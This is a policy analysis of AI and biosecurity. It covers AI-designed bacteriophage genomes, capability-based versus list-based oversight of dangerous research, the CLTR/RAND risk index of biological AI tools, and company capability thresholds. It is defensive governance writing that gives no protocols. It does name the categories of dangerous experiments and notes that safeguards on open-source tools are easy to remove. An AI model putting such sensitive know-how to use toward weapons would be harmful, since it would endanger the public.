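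The strategy also depends on having enough time between the warning and the harm. Berke told Pappas that researchers do not know whether a full ability to design viruses would follow the early signs in six months, a year or longer. If a developer has already released the model's trained parameters, a reassessment can still guide screening and vaccine work, but the developer cannot recall the model.

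### AI-designed bacteriophages

The first major test came from researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, who released their results in September 2025 and published them in *Science* in August 2026. They used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team made 285 of the designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. A mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to a related natural phage, a result that could eventually be useful in medicine.

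This made the unqualified statement in the committee's summary out of date. An AI tool had designed working viral genomes, and existing data had been sufficient for at least one well-studied group of viruses. A week after the review's release, committee member Alexander Titus had argued in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* that people often overstated the risks and that designing a functional new virus was still far beyond AI. The result also undercut the second claim, which, for viruses in general, had held for about six months.

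The narrower formal conclusion still stands. These phages cannot infect people, and the team excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi from the training data. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about whether AI could design a virus that infects people. It also does not resolve the committee's doubts about virulence and transmissibility, because multiplying in a dish of bacteria is far simpler than spreading through a human population.

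Whether the viruses were designed "from scratch" depends on what the phrase means. A model composed the whole genome, but the viruses still owe much to nature and are more than 90% similar to known phages. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford who did not take part in the study, told The New York Times (2026) that they were not radically new and relied on the same underlying biology as natural species. He did not regard them as merely weakened copies, though, because some multiplied faster than their natural relative.

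The result supports the committee's view on production. AI supplied many plausible designs, but skilled researchers still had to build and test them in the laboratory to find the ones that worked. About 94% of the designs that the team made did not produce viable viruses. That rate comes from one group of harmless phages, though, and is weak evidence of how other kinds of virus would behave.

The same figures show how much depends on the wording of an if-then trigger. The last row of the table refers to models that could "predictably" generate a new virus able to replicate, and sixteen successes in 285 attempts might or might not count as predictable. If the agencies decided that they did, concern about the usability of the technology would rise, but a phage that infects only bacteria would score very low as a weapon against people. The agencies could reasonably leave phage research alone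 and watch more closely for similar work on other viruses. Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity specialist at Fordham University's law school, made a similar distinction, telling Pappas that scientists should be very cautious about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life, and should not do so without safeguards.

Other experts disagreed about how alarming the result was. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, writing alongside the paper in *Science*, said that AI could now compose viral genomes but that the governance to steer this ability safely did not exist. The Next Web's *‘The governance does not exist’* also quoted Tom Ellis of Imperial College London, who called the threat "very overblown" and stressed how small and easy to make this genome was. Their disagreement is about how much success with one of the simplest viruses shows about harder cases,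 not about the experiment itself, and nobody has yet published evidence that would settle it.

### What the horizon scans add

NTI's two scans of 2026 give a broader, less dramatic picture than the phage result. Nikki Teran wrote both, drawing on published research and interviews. The winter edition, published in March, drew on 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. The spring edition covered developments up to the beginning of April. NTI says it invites earlier participants back for each new scan, which makes the editions easier to compare but also means they partly repeat the same people's views.

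On viruses, the winter scan reported that AI had "preliminary capabilities of novel virus design", citing the phage work. Some of the experts considered the models behind that work revolutionary, while others found them less impressive than they had expected. "Preliminary" seems the right word. The committee's "no" is out of date for viruses in general, but the scans report nothing that would justify a plain "yes" for viruses that threaten people.

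The finding on modifying pathogens has held up better. The spring scan reported that large biological models still predicted the effects of viral mutations poorly, especially in cases unlike their training data, and that tools built for a specific task usually did better. This is close to the committee's finding, although better performance on a specific task could still matter if that task were a worrying one.

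Protein design tools have continued to improve, becoming faster and combining jobs that used to need several programs. This strengthens the committee's finding that AI could already design simple biomolecules, but it gives no reason to think that a toxin would cause more than local harm. Pappas also reported that Microsoft found in 2025 that safety checks on DNA orders missed some AI-generated toxic proteins, and that software patches then reduced the weakness. This supports the committee's request for better screening and affects the potential for mitigation more than the scale of an attack.

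Laboratories have changed more slowly. In one project described in the spring scan, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used OpenAI's GPT-5 to design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Yet the experts said such laboratories could mostly automate particular workflows and lacked the flexibility of a human researcher. They still saw the gap between computation and physical work as a significant constraint. They thought the most transformative development in the next two to five years would be systems that design molecules, test them and retrain themselves on the results in a continuous cycle. If that happened, the committee's distinction between design and production would matter much less.

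Leaving out general-purpose models is now the review's most outdated decision. The spring scan found that AI agents able to write and correct code had made computational biology accessible to more people, which increases the number of capable users but doesn't improve the best possible design. The interviews ended months before OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do protein-design work. A review that covered only specialised tools would now miss part of the design capability and most of the effect on beginners.

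A second National Academies committee has a wider remit. Its study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, is still in progress and will consider both language models and biological tools, with a focus on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is sponsoring the study. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for American biodefence and called for investment in evaluating models and in defensive uses of AI.

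American research policy has not yet settled who should reassess a result like the phage genomes, or how. In July 2026 the National Institutes of Health introduced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The agency told The New York Times that the policy did not prohibit computer-based research unless it involved "an entity of concern". Officials can recognise a known virus such as smallpox as one, but Hanke said there was no agreed way to judge the danger of a new virus that an AI model had designed.

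## Should capabilities or lists of pathogens be classified?

Many biosecurity rules apply only to pathogens and toxins on government lists. A virus newly designed by an AI model will not be on any list. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) proposed that people who test biological AI tools should classify what the tools can do instead of relying on lists of pathogens.

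They argue that evaluators can match the abilities of AI models to the kinds of biological research that scientists and officials have, over decades, worked out are the most worrying. Tests should then, they say, measure the abilities themselves, not how a model handles particular pathogens. Since nobody can test for everything at once, they recommend starting with the abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

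### Experiments of concern

The modern list of worrying research goes back to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the 2004 Fink report. Its committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that scientists should submit for review before starting: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon. The committee included only experiments that were feasible or foreseeable in the near future, and it expected others to widen the list over time. The classes describe results, so a reviewer can apply them to unlisted organisms.

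Two years later, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council published *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), known as the Lemon-Relman report after its co-chairs. Its committee knew that readers hoped for a list of future threats but declined to write one because it thought such a list would stay useful for months rather than years. It told policymakers to look at the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous and at how new technology might change them. It still took the pathogens already on official lists seriously, because it thought they might be the most accessible ones for an attacker without much expertise.

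The US government took up only part of this advice. Its 2012 policy on dual-use research covered certain types of experiment only when scientists performed them on listed pathogens. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, thought this scope was a poor fit. They cited a 2009 survey of life scientists in which more than two-thirds of those who said their work had dual-use potential were doing work that the policy would not have covered. The survey suggests that the list left out much of what researchers themselves considered sensitive, though it does not show that most dangerous research escaped review, because scientists can misjudge their own work.

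In May 2024 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which used a list of pathogens and toxins to define only one of its two categories of research. Category 1 covered work on listed pathogens and toxins that scientists could reasonably expect to produce one of nine results, such as greater transmissibility. Category 2 covered work on any pathogen that might give it enhanced pandemic potential, and this work needed an additional department-level review. Research that met both definitions went into Category 2. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times that he would give the new policy an A minus and that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

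Pannu and colleagues took their categories of research from this policy, and they recommended that evaluators begin with the capabilities matching Category 2.

### What replaced the 2024 policy

The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. Executive Order 14292 had taken effect the day before, according to the University of Georgia's information sheet for its researchers, *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. The order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy. The University of Maine told its staff that the order also led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to end its support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in certain foreign countries and suspend its other support for such research.

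The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. Its drafters described it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The table compares it with the two categories it replaced.

| | 2024 policy, Category 1 | 2024 policy, Category 2 | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Pathogens and toxins drawn mainly from existing lists | Any pathogen that has pandemic potential or may gain it through the work | Any biological agent, including toxins |
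| Results of concern | Nine | Four | Seven |
| Further condition | Others could misapply the work to pose a significant threat, with little or no modification | The resulting pathogen may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security | The work could have significant negative consequences for society |
| What follows | Review by the institution and the funding agency | The same, plus review by the department | No federal funding for dangerous work; independent review of potentially dangerous work |

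The government merged the nine results of concern in Category 1 into six and added a seventh from Category 2, the revival of an eradicated or extinct agent. Most of the results can still be traced to the Fink report, so an evaluator could update the match between research and AI capabilities to fit the new policy without much trouble. The government also dropped the list of pathogens, a move in the direction that Pannu and colleagues favoured.

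However, the new policy dropped the separate category for pandemic pathogens. It still has two grades, but they depend on how likely a worrying result is. Research is "dangerous" if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of such a result, and "potentially dangerous" if it merely could lead to one. Evaluators can no longer cite American research policy as a precedent for putting pandemic pathogens in a separate category.

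Neither policy has done much to govern AI models directly. In 2024 the government encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational work that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. The 2026 policy, apart from its exception for entities of concern, applies only once someone proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational research. The White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

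The new system is also unfinished. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Research that NIH had already flagged would remain suspended until the agencies finalised their guidance and review arrangements, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a bulletin from an American federation of biology societies.

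### From experiments to AI capabilities

Pannu and colleagues argued that categories officials wrote for laboratories should also apply to biological AI models, because the models are meant to make laboratory work easier or unnecessary. Researchers who study how a virus spreads, for instance, have traditionally relied on trial and error and long series of experiments. A model that accurately predicted the results would give its users some of the same knowledge faster and more cheaply. If a review committee would have wanted to review the experiments beforehand, someone should examine the model too.

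The paper's table pairs each category of research with an illustrative example of an emerging AI capability. By early 2025, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of these capabilities, which concerned viruses that evade immunity. They had also used computers to explore the design of more toxic molecules. Later proposals to restrict biological data build on the same capabilities.

The comparison with experiments is useful but imperfect. A review committee judges the likely results of one project with a stated aim and a known team, whereas a model has no single aim, and its developer may not know who is using it after release. A laboratory can also release a pathogen by accident, which a computer model cannot do, so the only part of the old concern that applies to models is what people could do with the knowledge. That concern has a long history, since reviewers have used the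 research categories to decide which findings scientists should publish.

The categories also fit specialised AI tools better than general-purpose models. They describe changes to a pathogen or toxin, which a specialised tool might predict or design. A general-purpose model may matter more because it explains a method or helps plan a project, and no class of experiment corresponds to that. Pannu and colleagues wrote mainly about models trained on biological data, and said that nobody outside the developers had yet published a biosecurity assessment of these models.

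They acknowledged that their capabilities were generic and that others still had to turn them into tests. A test for a language model may be a bank of questions, but a tool that works with genetic sequences can't answer questions, so evaluators have to give it a computational task. The evaluation of Evo 2, a large model trained on genetic sequences, reused ProteinGym, an existing set of tasks for measuring how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins.

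A model's good score on a computer test may not predict whether its designs work in living things. Evaluators could check directly by making what the model designed and seeing whether it works, but for a worrying capability this would create the danger the test was meant to prevent. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which should measure the same ability with less risk of an accident. How well such a test works depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the worrying one, which evaluators cannot easily confirm without doing the dangerous work.

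### What lists are good for

With a list, a scientist can look up an organism and find out whether a rule applies, and Pannu and colleagues accepted that this clarity makes policies easy to follow. Lists also work well for controlling physical things. Millett and colleagues, whose article criticises the overuse of lists, called them an excellent tool for controlling access to whole organisms. A customs officer has to know which shipments need a licence, and a law that makes it a crime to possess certain pathogens has to name them.

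The US government's 2026 policy keeps existing lists in use, since it does not alter export controls or the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) observed that, beyond this programme, the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. Abolishing lists would therefore mean replacing the part of the system with the most legal force.

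Lists work less well when officials use them to anticipate danger. They include only threats that somebody has already recognised, and updates can be slow. Millett and colleagues described a bacterial strain that American regulators added to their list six years after scientists had identified it. The scope of an entry can also cause problems, since one that is too broad covers harmless relatives of a pathogen and gets in the way of public health research, while one that is too narrow misses relatives that are just as dangerous. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, a 2017 review of the field, attributes the risk to what an agent does rather than to its identity. Scientists can now combine parts of several organisms, and the result may not belong to any listed species.

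A model that does badly on questions about every pathogen on an official list could still be very good at predicting how changes to viral proteins affect immunity in general, and someone could apply that ability to a virus that is not on the list. Evaluators who test only the listed pathogens might therefore wrongly conclude that the model is safe to release. To avoid this mistake, Pannu and colleagues recommended tests that do not depend on the pathogen.

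Their recommendation has a difficulty, though, because a concern about capabilities can still lead to practical rules about organisms. If biological models do worse in cases unlike their training data, as NTI's spring scan reported, a model may have an ability for one group of viruses but not another, and a single general score would hide the difference. Evaluators may therefore have to choose several kinds of organism on which to test a capability. Developers who leave worrying data out of a model's training, as the developers of the AI-designed phages did, also have to decide which organisms' data to remove.

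The main drawback of giving up lists is vagueness. Under an earlier American policy, reviewers had to decide whether research was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Millett and colleagues pointed out that this could mean either that a researcher would not be surprised if the work created one or that they would be surprised if it did not, and that the first reading covers far more research. The government later defined the phrase as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This helps, but reviewers could still disagree about a borderline project, which would not happen if they only had to check whether a pathogen was on a list.

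Reactions to the 2026 policy showed how much this matters in practice. The federal health-preparedness agency's summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), calls the policy a "single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, thought that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy defined several categories of research broadly and that stopping such research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society represents scientists whose funding is at stake, which gives it a reason to criticize the wording that Lipsitch does not have.

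A rule about results can work if someone maintains it. iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, has required prior approval for certain activities since 2019, whatever organism a team uses. These include all seven of the Fink report's experiments of concern. The organisers have revised their definitions in light of experience. Their task is much easier than applying one definition across every federally funded laboratory, because they run a single competition and can answer a team's questions directly.

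Millett and colleagues recommended lists of organisms where officials need a narrow and specific reference, as in law enforcement, and functions or broader principles where the aim is to anticipate new risks. Testing an AI model before its release has the second aim, so the case for classifying capabilities in AI evaluations is strong, whether or not lists have done the job governments created them for.

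### Pandemics first, or likelier harms?

Pannu and colleagues thought all the capabilities in their table deserved assessment. Because of the scale of the harm, they gave priority to those that could help create something transmissible and lead to a pandemic, or to a similar event among animals or plants or in the environment. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread between people can injure large groups, but Pannu and colleagues called them "self-limited". A pathogen that spreads unchecked can overwhelm health systems, and the measures needed to contain it also do damage.

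Pannu and colleagues start their ranking from consequences, whereas the 2018 National Academies ranking depended heavily on feasibility. The National Academies committee placed making harmful biochemicals inside the body at the top and creating new pathogens near the bottom. Pannu and colleagues would nearly reverse that order. The 2018 committee also considered casualties and defences, but it did not require that a capability be able to cause a pandemic to receive the highest level of concern.

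A reviewer who starts with feasibility would soon want to examine a tool that helps design toxins, because the 2025 National Academies review found that AI could already do such work. A reviewer who starts with consequences would first examine a tool that might help design a transmissible virus, even if it did not yet work. The 2024 policy took the second approach, placing work to make a toxin more potent in Category 1 and reserving Category 2 for pathogens. The same tool can therefore rank high on one scale and lower on the other without either reviewer being wrong about the science.

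Each approach has a practical drawback. A ranking by feasibility goes out of date as technology improves, which the phage experiment began to show within months of the 2025 review. A ranking by consequence is more stable, because the harm a pandemic would do changes much less from year to year, but it may lead evaluators to spend scarce time looking for abilities that almost no model has. Pannu and colleagues replied that finding this out would itself be "extremely informative".

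A more serious objection is that putting pandemics first neglects smaller but more likely attacks. The authors acknowledged that their order departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on common accidents with limited consequences. They answered that evaluators cannot test for every possible misuse, however minor, and that a pandemic would do enough harm to justify starting there.

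Whether this answer succeeds depends on numbers that the authors did not provide. Suppose, using invented figures, that a local toxin attack is a thousand times as likely as a deliberately caused pandemic, and that the pandemic would harm 100,000 times as many people. The expected harm from the pandemic is then 100 times as great, and the authors' order is right. If the local attack is instead a million times as likely, its expected harm is ten times that of the pandemic, and the order is wrong. A proper comparison would also have to account for how much AI changes each likelihood.

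Their answer is more convincing as advice on where to begin testing than as a guide to what to restrict. An evaluator with time for only one test can reasonably choose the one most relevant to the worst outcome. The authors also expected progress in different capabilities to be somewhat correlated, so a test for one might give some warning about others, though they said this needed more research. But the developer of a toxin-design tool already knows that it will not start a pandemic, and still has to decide who should have access.

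## How are individual biological AI tools scored?

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and RAND Europe published in September 2025, assesses 57 leading tools individually. It is based mainly on published research about the tools, not on new tests. It recommends action on 13 of the 57 but does not name them.

### From 1,131 tools to 57

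Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that nobody had published an assessment of the risk from current or future tools of this kind. The index team therefore began by finding out which tools existed. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, described six steps: the researchers defined categories of tool, searched for examples, made a shortlist, surveyed the field, scored each finalist and combined the scores.

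The table lists the eight categories with an everyday description of each.

| Category | What the tools do in ordinary research |
|---|---|
| Protein engineering | Design or alter proteins, for example for medicines |
| Small biomolecule design | Propose small molecules, such as possible drugs |
| Viral vector design | Design modified viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Plan changes to DNA or compose longer sequences |
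| Pathogen property prediction | Estimate the traits of a pathogen from data about it |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Predict how a pathogen and its host affect each other |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Predict immune responses and propose vaccine candidates |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Plan, simulate or run laboratory work |

The team found 1,131 tools from 76 countries by searching the scientific literature, asking experts for suggestions and running some targeted searches. From the tools that might be at the frontier of ability, they chose 57 finalists, about 5% of the total, from 24 countries. They wanted the finalists to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

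Because the team chose the finalists this way, they are not a representative sample of all 1,131 tools. Most of the other tools are probably less capable, so the index does not support applying the finalists' share of red ratings to the full set, which would give about 258 red tools. The team did not score the 1,074 tools it left out, so the lack of a rating does not mean a tool is of low concern.

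### Two scores and three action levels

The team scored each finalist on its misuse-relevant capabilities (what it can do that might contribute to harm) and on its maturity and availability (how well developed it is and how easily people can get it). They then combined the two scores into a composite score, which placed the tool in one of three action levels.

| Action level | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the authors advise |
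|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 22.8% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26.3% | Consider action, after assessing the tool individually |
| Neither | 29 | 50.9% | No immediate action |

A tool's rating depends partly on its availability, which can make a large difference. Suppose a company keeps a very capable tool for its own scientists, while a university lets anyone download a somewhat weaker one. The company's tool is more worrying on capability alone, but far more people could misuse the university's. If the company later put its tool online, the case for a higher rating would be stronger even though the software had not changed.

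Two tools may receive the same composite rating for different reasons. A government might ask a company to keep restricting access to its tool, but the same request would be useless for a university's tool if thousands of people already had copies. Officials therefore need both underlying scores to choose a response, much as readers of the 2018 National Academies ranking needed the four factors as well as the overall level.

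*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, assigns tiers based on capability, accessibility and the possible consequences of affecting a given biological function. The review describes the tiers as a "coordinating heuristic", not a validated scoring system. It also argues that a tier depends on context, because the same capability can support routine work on treatments or contribute to serious misuse.

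A red rating marks a tool as a priority for further attention. Zakaria recommended urgently assessing these tools in greater depth, including by direct testing, and investing in technical safeguards and oversight. The rating does not mean that anyone has shown the tool can help to make a weapon, or that its developer should withdraw it. It also does not account for the tool's benefits, and Zakaria listed cost-benefit analysis and threat modelling among the improvements for future assessments.

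Withdrawing most of the red tools would come too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of them (8 of 13) are fully open source. The same report cites a separate survey that found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Halstead noted that users can usually remove safeguards from open-source tools easily and cheaply. Once such a tool has been released, most of the useful action has to come from others, such as companies that screen DNA orders, or from the developers of the next version.

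The index does not specify exactly what officials should do about a red tool. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), by Allison Berke and colleagues at RAND, links hazardous capabilities and risk thresholds to particular policy responses. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools.

### Scoring a modification instead of a tool

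In February 2026 RAND published another method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, which *BioTIER* cites alongside the index. It covers only the use of AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses, so it is much narrower than the index, which has eight categories. Reviewers score how serious a modification would be and how much skill it would require. Serious modifications that require little skill are the most worrying.

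The index gives each tool one overall rating, while the risk-scoring tool lets the score vary with the modification and the user. For example, a design program might help a specialist team make a serious change but help a beginner make only trivial ones. A single rating would hide this difference. Separate scores would show that the main concern is use by specialists, and that the program would need reassessment if it gained a simpler interface, which could let beginners make the serious change too.

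Skill is also different from availability. Anyone may be able to download a program that only a few hundred people can operate. Such a program could score high for availability in the index while its skill score kept the level of concern down.

However, skill is hard to judge from a scientific paper. The people who describe a tool usually built it, and they may not notice which steps other people would be unable to do. A reviewer also has to decide how much of the laboratory work to count. The index avoids part of this difficulty, since it is fairly easy to check whether a tool is available to download.

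Both methods draw on ideas the National Academies published in 2018. The seriousness of a modification resembles their "usability as a weapon", and the skill score covers part of their "requirements of actors". An agency could use the index to decide which tools to look at and the risk-scoring tool to examine particular uses of them.

### Why reviewers read papers instead of running tests

Companies commonly test a chatbot by asking it for harmful information. Halstead argued that this is much riskier with a biological tool. Testers usually want to know whether a chatbot can give a novice information that experts already have, but with a design tool they may need to know whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has yet, such as a design for a new virus.

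A successful test would therefore create part of the danger it was meant to assess, and Halstead considered testing the virus itself too dangerous and too costly. Even a test run only on a computer can be hazardous. Smith, Rose and colleagues warned in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that writing one may involve working out how to do a task that a weapons developer would also have to do.

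Scoring these tools is also difficult in practice. Smith and colleagues at CLTR pointed out that biological tools take different inputs, produce different outputs and require different expertise. A test for a protein-design program will not work on a genome-assembly program, so evaluators would have to build many tests. They would also have to find people able to use each tool well, since a poor result might only mean that the tester had used the tool badly.

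Testing only the riskiest tools would require knowing which ones they are. With general-purpose models, officials can start with a few large companies or with the models trained with the most computing power, but this works poorly for biological tools. AlphaFold 2, one of the most successful, took about 3 × 10²¹ computing operations to train, according to Smith and colleagues. A 2023 American executive order required developers of biological models to report to the government only above 10²³ operations, about 33 times as many. By Halstead's count, only three publicly known models appeared to exceed that level at the time. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

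Halstead proposed that governments list potentially dangerous capabilities, estimate how much risk each would create, and regularly search published research for signs that existing tools have them, updating the list and estimates each time. This is cheaper than testing and is not meant to discover anything new. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, likewise suggests that governments might do better to start with literature-based assessments and voluntary guidelines than with requirements on developers.

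*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government test tools directly. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would evaluate leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other American agencies and the international network of AI safety institutes. One advantage of this proposal is that a public body would run the sensitive tests and could keep the results confidential.

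The two sides are closer than they first appear. Smith and colleagues would start with the literature on a broad range of tools, then consider testing the high-risk kinds if the literature did not provide enough information for a decision. The index fits this sequence, since it sorts the tools using published evidence and then recommends a closer examination of the most worrying. Reviewing the literature is a sensible way to start with more than a thousand tools, but it is a weak basis for an expensive or restrictive decision about one of them, at least where a safe test could provide better evidence.

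### How far can the scores be trusted?

A score based on published literature can be too high, because developers tend to publish their best results and a tool that did well in a paper may do worse on unfamiliar data. It can also be too low, because scientists report on the tasks they built a tool for and may never have tried the one that worries a biosecurity reviewer. If a company publishes very little, a reviewer might give its tools low scores when "unknown" would be more accurate.

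Reviewers are another source of error, because two specialists can read the same paper and disagree about whether a result is relevant to misuse. Zakaria reported how many tools fell into each action level, but not how often reviewers agreed. Raw agreement would have to be fairly high to be reassuring. Two people who sorted the 57 tools at random, using each level as often as the index does, would still agree on about 38% of them (0.23² + 0.26² + 0.51²). If two real reviewers agreed on 70%, that would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

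Disagreements near a boundary would also change the headline result. Moving three tools from red to amber would reduce the red share from 23% to 18%. The finding that some leading tools need a closer look would still hold, but a rule that applied only to red tools would no longer cover those three.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and the number of tools was growing fast in all eight categories. The AI-designed bacteriophage genomes became public in the same month as the index. A 2025 rating may still be accurate for the version reviewed, but an official would have to check whether developers had since released a better version or made the tool easier to obtain.

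AI agents are a problem for scoring tools one at a time. Lee and colleagues found that an agent can take over the first steps of using a tool, so many more people might become able to use it while its score for misuse-relevant capabilities stays the same. Zakaria warned that fixed categories miss risks that arise where technologies meet.

Scoring every combination of tools is unrealistic because the 57 finalists alone make 1,596 possible pairs, without counting combinations with general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum focused its July 2026 brief on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or planning, especially when agents use them. It gave less attention to many defensive and analytic tools, such as those for quality control. The same focus would make an assessment more manageable, but reviewers would still have to guess which combinations to examine.

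### The Risk Index Observatory

RAND has acknowledged that existing assessments are mostly static, and it is developing the Risk Index Observatory (RIO) to keep the index up to date. It plans to use automated web searches to find new tools soon after their release. A language model would read the technical descriptions and help with a first screening, and experts would review the tools that seemed most important. RIO would provide early warnings about new high-risk capabilities and identify which types of tool and which regions need more scrutiny.

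Faster updates should help keep scores current, but they will not improve the underlying evidence. A language model that reads an incomplete paper lacks the same information as a human reviewer, and might overlook a worrying tool described only in medical terms. Experts would then never see that tool unless they also checked some of those the model had screened out. The share of worrying tools in that sample would be a useful measure of how well the screening worked.

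The observatory would also offer a calculator that takes a model's characteristics and the developer's release plans, then gives a risk estimate and suggests voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate. This limit is necessary because developers would supply the information themselves and would have an interest in a low score. The calculator could still be valuable because developers could use it before release. A university team, for example, could decide to restrict access to its tool, whereas a red rating after release might come too late.

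### How much should be public?

The published index describes its method and overall results but does not name the finalists. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a deliberate precaution against an information hazard. Most of the information about each tool is already public, but a list of the 13 red tools would save someone who wanted to cause harm much of the work of sorting through more than a thousand. They could also download most of the listed tools, since 8 of the 13 are open source. Before the index existed, Halstead had similarly argued that governments should not share literature-based assessments publicly because they could draw attention to dangerous information.

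Withholding the tools' names also hinders people trying to reduce the risk. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to know which American and British rules covered the tools in one of the index's categories. Without the names, they had to build a substitute list from a public database of 361 models, and could assign only 103 of these to a country. They acknowledged that their list differed from the index's and lacked some influential tools. Their findings about gaps in the law may well be right, but the substitute list cannot show how far those gaps affect the tools that the index rated red. Manlangit and colleagues then withheld some of their own data for the same reason that the index's tool names were withheld.

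Confidential ratings are also difficult to correct. An outside scientist who knows that a tool performs badly in practice cannot object to a red rating they don't know about, and nobody outside the project can point out that a worrying tool received no rating. Confidentiality may be tolerable while the ratings only guide further research. It would be much harder to defend if a funder or regulator used the ratings to restrict a laboratory's work, because the laboratory would need to see the reasons for a rating to challenge it.

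RAND plans a compromise for the observatory, with general summaries on a public website and detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences". This would give the details to officials who can act on them. But the finalists came from 24 countries, and some of those governments may not be among the trusted audiences, even though they are best placed to talk to the developers. Officials who receive the ratings may also accept them without checking them independently.

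More checking is possible without publishing the list. The index's raters could tell each developer privately how they had rated its tool and correct any factual mistakes. They could also have a second team rate a sample of the tools under a confidentiality agreement, without seeing the original ratings, and publish only how often the two teams agreed.

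## How do AI companies and governments set thresholds for general-purpose models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy that sets capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. These policies are largely voluntary, but they affect far more people than ratings of specialised tools do, because a company that moves a model into a higher class usually restricts what all its ordinary users can ask.

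### The thresholds in force

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, presumably because staff could misuse an unreleased model or outsiders could steal it.

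Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, also has two thresholds, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with new models). CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises at least the protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls.

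CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare human expertise currently needed to develop them. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would without the model have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. For such a model, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and would advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

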